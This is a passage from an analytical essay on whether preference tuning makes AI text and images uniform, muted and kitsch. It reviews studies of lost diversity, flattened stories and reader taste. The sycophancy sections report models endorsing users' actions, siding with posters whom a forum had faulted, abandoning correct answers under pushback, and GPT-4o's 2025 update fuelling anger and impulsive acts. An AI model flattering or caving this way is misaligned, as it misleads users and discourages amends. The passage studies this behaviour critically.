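A fall from 6.9 distinct stories to 2.6 is hard to judge because nobody knows what the right number is. Some of the base model's variety may have been nonsense, and sixteen people given the same prompt would also produce some overlapping plots. Hu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) that researchers should compare a model's range of outputs with a reference, such as the range of valid answers that people would give. They cite a benchmark on which leading models produced far fewer distinct outputs than human writers, and on which diversity fell with each stage of training. This supports the common view that models are too uniform.

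That view doesn't hold everywhere. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two of a model's answers matched and divided this by how often two people's answers matched. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On three opinion surveys, three of the four small models tested had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level.

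The result was different for computer programs. The researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions to the same problems. Programs from two Gemma models varied less than the human solutions, while programs from two Qwen models varied more. All four models had already been through instruction training, so this training doesn't always leave a model's programs more uniform than people's.

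Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio on every survey came within 10 per cent of the human level. Fine-tuning also made overly uniform models more varied on programs, and overly diverse models less so. But a small amount of data could make things worse. The model that had started close to the human level on surveys lost more than half its effective choices on one of them before recovering.

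This fits what happened to Olmo 3. Imitation seems to move a model towards the variety of what it imitates, and two teacher models offer less variety than many people do. But Skobelev and colleagues did not test stories or preference tuning. A model might need far more examples to learn the range of human stories than to learn the range of answers to a survey question, which has a short list of possible answers.

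### An experiment on preferences alone

To isolate the effect of preferences, researchers would need to start with a model that had not already learned from other models to write uniformly. They could fine-tune a base model on stories by many different people until its stories varied about as much as the human ones. They would then generate pairs of stories with that model, have one group of people rate each story for coherence, and ask another group to choose between the stories in each pair. If the researchers kept only pairs with equal ratings, they would be less likely to confuse typicality bias with a preference for good writing.

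The next step would be to run DPO on several copies of the model, using the same pairs but changing which story counts as the winner.

| How the winner is decided | What should happen if typicality bias is the cause |
|---|---|
| People's choices | The stories become much more alike. |
| People's choices, with pairs removed until the more typical story wins exactly half the time | The stories become only slightly more alike. |
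| A coin toss | The variety hardly changes. |

All the copies should be trained with the same β, number of pairs and number of steps. If the copy trained on coin tosses narrowed as much as the others, the cause would be the training procedure rather than people's taste. If the copy trained on the balanced pairs narrowed as much as the one trained on all the choices, people's preferences would matter, but not because of familiarity. Raters might agree that certain plots are better, and the optimum would concentrate on those plots anyway.

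Another copy of the model could learn by imitating only the winning stories. Comparing it with the DPO copy would show whether the narrowing comes from the choices themselves or depends on how developers use them in training.

Testing why different models write alike requires two base models trained on different text. Each would be tuned once on the same people's choices and once on choices made by coin toss. If both models moved towards the same few stories only when tuned on the people's choices, preferences could explain why so many chatbots compare time to a river. If both already favoured that comparison before any tuning, most of the explanation would lie in their training text.

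## Do preference-trained models sweeten and flatter?

The three stories about Elara's disappearance were much alike, but they weren't cheerful. Broch's and Kundera's views predict that tuned models should leave out what is unwelcome and flatter their users, which is a more specific prediction than sameness. Researchers have looked for the omissions mainly in stories and for the flattery mainly in advice.

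### Less conflict, but still some sadness

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* as examples of professional fiction, though Greenberg had called the magazine high-class kitsch. They cut each story off at four different points and had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write the rest, using both the base model and the version from each later stage of training. They then compared the results with the original text, using a classifier to label every sentence with its main emotion.

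| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The finished model wrote less than half as much conflict as the human writers, which fits the prediction. But sadness, loss, warmth and affection all held fairly steady after supervised fine-tuning. If preference tuning had sweetened the stories, they should have contained less grief and more affection. The stories lost quarrels and surprises, so "muted" describes them better than "sweet". HPSv3 likewise penalised angry faces more than sad ones.

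Li and colleagues say the finished model ended up further from human authors than the base model had been, but their percentages don't support this. The base model's share of conflict was 27 points above the human share, and the finished model's was about 12 points below it. For neutral sentences, both models differed from humans by about 16 points. Training seems instead to have overcorrected a melodramatic base model.

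Preference training may not go too far in every model. Conflict and surprise together made up 41 per cent of the human authors' sentences, compared with about 20 per cent for the finished OLMo and 39, 35 and 33 per cent for the tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The gap also depends on which human writers are used for comparison. Amateurs on StoryStar, a website with no editors, used conflict or surprise in only 23 per cent of their sentences, and OLMo's versions of their stories were about 6 percentage points lower.

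The best evidence of actual sweetening comes from *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025), which maps the relationships between characters in science-fiction stories. Characters in the generated stories had more positive relationships than those in the human-written ones, and few hostile ones. This is close to what Kundera would expect, but a comparison with human writers can't show whether preference tuning made the characters friendlier.

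Endings are harder to judge. *Fabula* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which writers complained that models' endings were predictable and overly moralistic. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by forecasting how a story will end. *New Yorker* stories scored 0.765 and stories by ten leading models scored 0.63, with stories by two groups of amateur writers in between. The models' stories became predictable well before the end.

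However, predictable endings can be sad as well as happy. Readers of *The Beggar Princess* know a wedding is coming, just as audiences at a tragedy expect somebody to die. To test Kundera's view, researchers would have to give a base model, its tuned version and human writers the same story openings, then count how many of each group's stories end happily.

Automatic scoring may do little to encourage tension. *Spoiler Alert* also examines a popular creative-writing benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 judges stories on 22 criteria, none of which directly covers tension. The leading models scored 81 to 84 out of 100, while the human groups, including the *New Yorker* authors, scored 44 to 78. A developer who tuned a model on those scores would have little reason to notice that its stories had lost tension.

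### How ratings reward agreement

Suppose a user asks, "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" One answer agrees, and another explains what modern artists were trying to do. If 55 out of 100 raters choose the answer that agrees, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 0.2 higher than the other. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by about seven. If the two were equally likely before tuning, the model then agrees 88 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent with β at 0.05. This can happen even if most raters aren't vain, because a few who find agreement polite or share the user's opinion are enough.

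Who does the rating also matters. A paid rater usually reads a stranger's question and has no stake in the answer, whereas someone who presses the thumbs-up button in a chatbot is rating an answer about their own opinion, poem or quarrel.

OpenAI added ratings of this second kind to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in an update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

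OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to this account, the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the users' response was good.

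This is good evidence that a company can make a model more flattering by following its users' approval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

The episode fits only half of the prediction. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so it did not leave out unpleasant feelings. It flattered users but could also portray everybody else unfavourably. Karsten Harries's "sour kitsch" describes this better than Kundera's image of children on the grass.

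### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected only posts that the forum had ruled against, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

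They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. About 1,600 imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's actions. The other 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

In the live chats, people whose actions the chatbot endorsed rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than people whose actions it criticised, and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62 and 28 per cent respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and in two of the experiments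 they were 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice.

The study had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people resisting criticism rather than from flattery. Training a model on these ratings would still teach it to take the user's side, whether people enjoyed the praise or disliked the criticism.

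### When the scoring model is the flatterer

Not all flattery comes from people's taste. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which developers use in place of human raters. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected human judgements on 100 pairs, with three people choosing between the plain and exaggerated answers. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases across the five features, and in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon.

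A majority vote of three people is noisy, so a second panel would also have disagreed with the first in some cases. But noise alone would not make the models' choices lean consistently in one direction. Across the features, a strong reward model's choices correlated with the exaggerated feature at +0.36 on average, while people's choices correlated with it at −0.12, which means people slightly disfavored what the model favored.

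Whether a scoring model favours flattery more than people do depends on the kind of model. Four reward models trained on preference data chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. Three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about 50 per cent of the time. Developers who let a general-purpose model choose the better answer in each training pair, as Olmo 3's did for some of their pairs, may end up with a model that flatters more than people want.

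The reward models were not much better at predicting people's choices, even though they chose flattery at the right overall rate. They disagreed with the human majority on 41 per cent of the flattery pairs, and random choice would have disagreed on about half. They had learned little about which flattering answers people accept and which they find cloying. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. Average disagreement fell to 32.5 per cent, but disagreement on flattery rose to 44 per cent, because those models had already been choosing flattery slightly less often than people did.

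Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters were indifferent to flattery, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results. This is probably because the raters were reading compliments to somebody else, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants were, or imagined they were, the person in the dispute. The compliments the raters read were also cruder, which could explain the difference too. One sample answer congratulates the user on an "insightful question" about exercise. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the person who asked and a stranger rate the same answers.

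### Which stage is to blame, and what newer models do

Sycophancy may start before preference tuning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even base models shifted towards B, and they shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from someone who was usually wrong. Giving more weight to the professor is hardly flattery, since a professor's opinion is some evidence.

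Giving way when a user objects is closer to flattery. After each answer, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when that training included supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. So learning to imitate example answers can teach a model to give way, although, as with Olmo 3, the examples may pass on the effects of other models' preference tuning.

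These were small models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones behave differently. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. One of these was that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. But the models' tendency to match their praise to the user's own preference was stronger than in the original study. Only three of the 50 findings had strengthened in this way.

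Developers can check factual answers against a key but can't check judgments of a user's poem that way. This would explain why models have become firmer about facts and more obliging about taste. If so, the remaining flattery is the kind Kundera described, because it concerns users' picture of themselves.

Models can still give up correct positions when users keep pressing them. *SPINE* (2026) tested models under pressure over many turns, and every model did this more often as the turns went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did it least. Models resisted unethical requests better than false assumptions.

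Companies can also reduce flattery when they try. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in 20-turn conversations in the ordinary chat interface. But the problem persists on some subjects. In figures for real conversations with Claude, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 25 per cent of conversations seeking guidance on relationships and 38 per cent of those on spirituality, and treated both subjects as exceptions.

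### When a pleasant answer misleads

Solomon saw nothing wrong with enjoying a tender feeling, and Furtak replied that feelings can be mistaken. A fair compromise is that a pleasant answer is harmless unless it misleads someone about something important.

Flattering advice often fails this test. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples is a user who made someone wait out of spite. If a chatbot tells her she was right, she has a false belief about a real quarrel, and the other person doesn't get an apology. Participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they had not knowingly agreed to be soothed, and Küpper's kitsch contract doesn't cover them. People who believed an AI had written the advice trusted it less than people who believed a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

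The same experiments partly support Solomon. The researchers varied the tone of the replies separately from their content, and a warm, human-sounding tone had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends. Being told that they had behaved well did change their minds. A chatbot could presumably be tender and still tell someone to apologise.

Agreement isn't always misleading. Participants in the live chats described their own conflicts, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that they deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants may have been in the right. Praise for a poem is harmless if the poet wrote it for her sister's birthday, but much less so if she is deciding whether to leave her job to write.

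A cheerful story usually passes the test. A child who hears that the lost dog got home isn't misled about any real dog. A story without conflict may be dull, but it isn't deceptive. Even a user who asked for a bleak story and got a reconciliation can see the mismatch and ask again, whereas someone who gets bad advice in a flattering form may never find out that it was bad.

The exception is a story about real events. A woman might ask a model to turn her grandfather's war diary into a story for his great-grandchildren. If the model kept the comradeship and left out the men he shot, the children would grow up with a false idea of him and of the war, and would have no reason to suspect it.

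## Does the approval survive a longer or more expert look?

If liking for kitsch is as shallow as critics believe, it should fade as people see more kitsch, and it should be weaker from the start in people who know a lot about art. Arielli expects standardised beauty to please at first and become dull later. A defender can answer that the enjoyment is real even if it fades or experts don't share it. Still, how long it lasts can be tested, and researchers have begun to study it.

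### Kinkade and Millais

In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting tested whether people come to like paintings simply by seeing them, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. He briefly showed students slides of famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. These students then preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen the slides. Cutting concluded that exposure helps to keep famous paintings famous. If exposure worked this way for every kind of picture, people should also grow fonder of kitsch, such as a kitten calendar, the more they see it.

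Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested whether people like bad pictures more after seeing them repeatedly. The good art was landscapes by the Victorian Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais, and the bad art was paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose glowing cottages are common among Stable Diffusion's training pictures. According to the University of Leeds, where two of the researchers worked, more than 100 students took part. The students saw some paintings once and others four or five times, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's.

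In the experiment, students liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated exposure. They tended to like the Millais paintings more, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The university's press release nevertheless quotes one of the researchers, Matthew Kieran, as saying that students liked Millais more. The experiment is therefore evidence only that Kinkade's appeal fades.

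The researchers think that repeated viewing helps people notice what is good or bad in a painting. In a 2013 blog post, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, they propose a "rough and ready test" by which a work is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it.

Cutting raised a statistical objection in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*. One bad painter can't represent all bad art, so the researchers needed at least two bad painters with similar results and two good ones, preferably all from the same period. Kinkade worked about a century after Millais, and students may have tired of Kinkade's colours more than his sentimentality. In his own experiments, Cutting compared pairs of paintings by the same artist with similar subjects and colours. He still accepted the general idea that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

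According to the blog post, the researchers considered including the painter Armen Eloyan in a follow-up. Critics had described his work as flagrantly tasteless, but after a while the researchers began to like it. They dropped him because they reasoned that they should have started to like bad paintings less. If researchers exclude every bad painter whose work they come to like, they can hardly find evidence against the theory that people don't come to like bad paintings.

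Boredom may also have caused the fall in liking. Cutting points out that overexposure is a familiar effect in laboratories and in ordinary life. Critics could reply that people get bored with Kinkade sooner because there is less to find in his pictures, which is roughly Kulka's complaint. The experiment can't confirm this, since nobody asked the students what they found in either painter.

The philosopher Bence Nanay objects that exposure experiments record spontaneous reactions to repeated glimpses, whereas philosophers usually think of aesthetic judgement as taking time and reflection. The exposure effect is also less dependable than it once seemed. The Psychologist describes a study in which repetition failed to make people like faces more, and a second entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science*, mentions recent work that calls the evidence "mixed". If repetition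 often has no effect, the result for Millais is unsurprising, but the fall in liking for Kinkade needs explaining.

Nanay's other objection matters more for generators, because their users seldom see the same sunset twice but may see hundreds of similar ones. He says that seeing one work repeatedly changes how much people like that work, but not how much they like others of the same kind. Cutting disagrees, citing an experiment in which people who had repeatedly seen certain Chinese characters or polygons also came to like new ones, though not as much. The Kinkade experiment doesn't show whether people who tire of one picture also tire of its style.

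### What a first choice leaves out

A rater who chooses between two pictures usually sees each only once. Ortlieb and Carbon borrowed a two-stage model from Graf and Landwehr's *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, in which people reach the second, slower judgement only if they are motivated to think further. A rater who clicks quickly is therefore mostly recording a first reaction.

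How long people look before choosing could make a large difference to a generator. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose a glowing cottage over a plainer one at first sight, but only 40 per cent would still choose it after a month with both on the wall. The Bradley-Terry formula scores the glowing cottage 0.41 higher than the plainer one on the first choices and 0.41 lower on the later ones. If the generator originally made the two equally often and β is 0.1, tuning on the first choices makes the glowing cottage 58 times as common as the plainer one, and tuning on the later choices reverses that ratio.

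For some purposes, the first choice is the right one to use. People look at a birthday card once or twice, so it only has to please them when they open the envelope. A picture for a bedroom wall has to please for longer, and so does a children's book that a parent will read aloud forty times. Even the 97 per cent win rate of Olmo 3's finished stories came from a model's comparison of single stories, not from readers who had returned to them over time.

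### Poems that were easy to like

The best-known evidence that ordinary readers like generated writing concerns poems by ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Porter and Machery ran two experiments with people who were not poetry experts. According to Smithsonian Magazine, each of the 1,634 participants in the first experiment read five poems by one famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five imitations of that poet. They correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or a machine 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They judged the imitations to be human-written more often than the real poems.

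In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the generated ones more favourably than the human ones. According to Nature Asia, people who were told that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities than people who were told that a human had, whoever the real author was. So readers may stop approving of a poem when they learn that AI wrote it, even if they would happily have read it again.

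Porter and Machery suggest that non-expert readers preferred the imitations because they were simpler and easier to understand, and that these readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence. Greenberg had drawn a similar contrast between Eddie Guest and Eliot. The explanation is plausible, but these results don't establish it, because the poems differed in more than difficulty. Researchers could test it by first giving some readers a short explanation of the hard lines. If those readers then preferred the real Eliot, the others had probably preferred the imitation because they couldn't follow him.

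The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution argued, however, that the poor quality of human taste doesn't much reduce the importance of the result. Both could be right, because bad poems that most people prefer will still find readers and get high preference scores.

### Trained writers and everyone else

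A later study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), compared the judgments of expert and general readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages by each author. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

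The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would imitate. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Question and type of AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better written: fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style: prompted models | 29% | 51% |
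| Closer to the author's style: fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted models follow from the odds ratios Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since readers had to pick one or the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means they preferred the human passages by about 2.8 to 1, not the roughly 8 to 1 the paper suggests.

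*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the trained writers' verdicts on the same passages as majority votes. Three writers judged each pair, and the human passage won in 82.7 per cent of pairs. This is higher than the 73 per cent of individual choices that favoured the human passage, because a vote among three people magnifies a moderate preference.

The results for prompted models support the critics of kitsch. General readers slightly preferred prose that trained writers mostly rejected, and they gave the reasons Greenberg would have expected. They praised passages that flowed well or were easier to follow, and called them moving or beautiful without explaining why. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The trained writers said more about the narrator's point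 of view, particular images and how the sentences worked.

The results for fine-tuned models are stronger evidence against the critics. Trained writers now preferred the AI passages, and general readers preferred them by a wider margin than before. If general readers only wanted easy, familiar prose, a model trained to write like one distinctive author should have lost some of their support. However, nobody compared the fine-tuned passages directly with the prompted ones, and the fine-tuned models covered only 30 of the 50 authors.

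Part of the change may be due to clichés. Software for detecting AI text identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The more a prompted passage looked like AI writing, the less trained writers liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that relationship. General readers didn't penalise such passages. Experienced readers may notice clichés more because they have met the same phrases more often.

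Trained writers can also favor a passage because it is easy to read. A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them and told them they had sometimes chosen AI passages. One admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over something more unusual. Experts are more likely to notice what is wrong with a passage, but only if they read it closely.

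None of this evidence shows whether the approval survives a longer look. The passages were short, and the human writers were imitating someone else's style. A reader might admire 450 words of imitation Rushdie but give up on a whole novel of it. The models date from 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite only one larger comparison, a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. That majority is slim, and the quiz also recorded only first readings.

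### Whether there was a preference to begin with

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings may not reflect any settled preference, so there may be nothing to fade on a longer look. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model. Developers assume that raters have preferences and that the task records them. But survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers.

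The researchers looked for the same thing in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of them, about 20 per cent, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 cases the exchange was exactly the same. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

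Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between these examples. Hardly anyone has a view about a routine greeting, so ratings of one contain no information about what the person values. The second rater may have found the answer balanced on one day and evasive on another, and both are reasonable responses. The researchers put 25 of the 44 cases in the first category and 14 in the second. They had selected these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the figures don't mean that more than half of all ratings are uninformative.

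A second collection, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. For pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent raters also tended to judge requests less harmful, and removing them changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. Because their errors tended to lean the same way, adding more raters would not cancel them out.

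But inconsistent ratings are different from fading approval. If people's ratings of a sunset vary at random, the average over many raters will still be about right. The average of first ratings will be too high if people nearly always lower their ratings later, and collecting more first ratings won't correct it. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence is mostly about random variation, and it concerns greetings, opinions and harm more than art. It does suggest that a single rating of a picture is a weak guide to what the same person will think next month. As they point out, the most widely used collections seldom have the same person rate an output twice, so developers usually can't check whether ratings change.

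### Experts as another audience

A defender of popular taste can say that trained writers are just another audience with its own habits. Bourdieu found that preferences in music and photography varied with schooling, and writers are schooled too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the critic Mark McGurl, who traced how American writing programmes moved from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades. A panel of graduates from 1950 might have rewarded different passages from those the 28 writers chose.

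Agreement among experts doesn't answer this objection. The trained writers' agreement about the quality of prompted passages was 0.41, while the general readers' was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The writers may have seen something real that the others missed, or they may agree because they took similar classes. General readers are also a much more varied group, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected them to agree less.

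The interviews also give the defender some support. After learning what they had chosen, several writers lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some shifted from judging the prose to saying that what matters is the effort and intention behind it. A reader can reasonably care who is speaking in a memoir, and people who judged the passages blind could not take that into account. The shift is therefore reasonable in part, even though it may look like changing the rules after losing.

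Even so, a taste acquired through training can pick out real features of a work. Anyone can count clichés once a trained reader has pointed them out. The audience who doubted Kulka's musicologist could hear for themselves that the alternatives were worse. Expertise also comes partly from having already taken the longer look, such as by reading hundreds of stories about vanished wives with cold pillows. If so, general readers who see enough similar work should move towards the experts' opinion without taking classes. We would not expect this if expert taste were only a social habit.

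### Asking again for eight weeks

Testing this would require people with and without an art education to rate generated work repeatedly. Researchers could show both groups pictures made from the same prompts by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by the version tuned on PickScore. They should add paintings of similar subjects by several artists whom critics despise and several whom critics admire, so that the result doesn't depend on Kinkade alone.

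Everyone would rate each picture at first sight and again after looking at it for a minute. They would then see some of the pictures twice a week for eight weeks, and others only at the end. Comparing the two sets would separate the effect of repetition from a general loss of enthusiasm for rating pictures. A few pictures should also appear twice in the first session, to measure how much ratings vary before opinions have had time to change. In the last session, participants would also rate new pictures from the same generators, to show whether they had tired of particular images or of the whole style.

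Few adults would reread the same story every week, so participants could instead read a new story from the same model each time. Someone who enjoyed the first story about Elara might be tired of her by the fifth, and a single rating can't measure that fatigue.

The most useful comparison would be between the experts' first ratings and how everyone else's ratings changed over time. If other people gradually stopped liking the pictures that experts had rated low at the start, experts would appear to reach quickly a conclusion that most people reach eventually. If the general group kept liking those pictures for eight weeks, the critics' claim that such liking is shallow would lose most of its factual support, at least over that period. If both groups' ratings fell for every kind of picture, that would suggest ordinary boredom.

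Defenders might accept that liking for the tuned pictures fades faster but see nothing wrong with a short pleasure. People get tired of pop songs without wishing they had never heard them. So the researchers should also ask participants whether they regret their first choices, and let each of them choose a print of any picture in the study to take home. Some may still choose the glowing cottage after eight weeks of looking at the alternatives, and it would be hard to argue that they don't really like it.

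## Is the cause averaging tastes, or seeking approval at all?

If some people still want the glowing cottage after eight weeks and others are sick of it, a generator could give it only to those who do. Whether this would reduce kitsch depends on whether kitsch comes from averaging tastes or from seeking approval at all.

Averaging tastes may cause the kitsch, as it did with the beach at sunset that few raters put first. In that case developers should stop pooling the choices of people with different tastes. But the cause may be the pursuit of approval itself. A generator trained to please one person would learn which effects work on that person and produce kitsch for them, so only a different goal would help. The cause may also be particular training choices, such as a reward model that scores glossy images too highly or a narrow set of fine-tuning examples. Developers could correct those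 and still train on people's choices.

### The most wanted painting

Komar and Melamid's polls are an unusually pure case of averaging tastes. Melamid recalled in The Independent that they began by raising $40,000. According to Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*, interviewers for the American poll telephoned a random sample of adults over twelve days in December 1993, and a typical interview took 24 minutes. The answers below come from the *List of USA Survey Results*.

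| Question | Most popular answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | Blue | 44% |
| Outdoor scene | Lakes, rivers and oceans | 49% |
| Season | Autumn | 33% |
| Animals | Wild | 51% |
| One person or several | A group | 48% |
| What the people are doing | Relaxing | 43% |

The artists combined the popular answers in one painting. Ross (1995), in *Poll Stars*, describes a tranquil landscape around a lake, with a group of people relaxing and a heroic George Washington. FAD Magazine also mentions a bellowing hippo. Washington is presumably there because 56 per cent preferred historical figures to recent ones when asked which famous people they would rather see. Half had said they didn't care whether a painting showed famous or ordinary people.

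Only one of the six answers in the table won a majority. If people's answers were independent, seven or eight of the 1,001 would have given all six. Some preferences probably go together, so the real number could be higher, but the interviewers never asked about a whole picture.

Even when a clear majority wants each feature of a painting, combining those features can produce a painting nobody wants. Suppose Ann wants a lake and deer but no president, Ben wants a lake and a president but no deer, and Cara wants deer and a president but no lake. Each feature wins by two votes to one, so the artist paints all three, and each person gets a feature they didn't want. The majorities in the actual survey also conflicted. Sixty per cent said a painting was better the more it resembled a photograph, but 53 per cent preferred visible brushstrokes to a smooth surface like a photograph's.

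Preference tuning doesn't usually have this fault, because raters compare whole pictures and can reject the one with the hippo. Even the sunset was a picture that most raters ranked second. The poll is closer to a data filter that scores composition, lighting and expression separately and adds up the scores.

The poll also shows that a list of popular features is a poor guide to what people like when they see it. Only 30 per cent preferred paintings that look different from reality, but 65 per cent had a favourable impression of Picasso's work. His fame may explain some of that. Norman Rockwell scored higher, at 81 per cent, as Greenberg would have expected.

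It is less clear that averaging made the painting kitsch. Melamid said that almost everyone he spoke to directly had the blue landscape in their head and could see it "down to smallest detail". If so, individuals already had the taste for blue landscapes, and averaging lost very little. *Komar and Melamid's Handmade Version of AI-generated Art* (Seemel, 2026) quotes this remark, but also quotes answers that suggest individual tastes were more varied. At public meetings, people described what they would commission from their favourite artist if money were no object. One person wanted an "abstract of scared cats", and another wanted Modigliani to paint a wife and Ben Shahn to paint grandchildren in hockey gear. A third wanted a childhood home in Fairbanks, Alaska, with a retired guide dog playing in the front yard in autumn.

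No poll of popular features would have produced these pictures, but some are at least as sentimental as the lake. The guide dog, for example, would be a good subject for Kulka's painter.

Averaging tastes does not always produce the same kind of painting. Seemel reports that Holland was the only country polled that preferred abstract work, so the same method gave the Dutch an abstract painting. Averaging reproduces whatever people agree on, and in most countries in the 1990s that was a blue landscape.

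### FLUX.1 Krea and one company's taste

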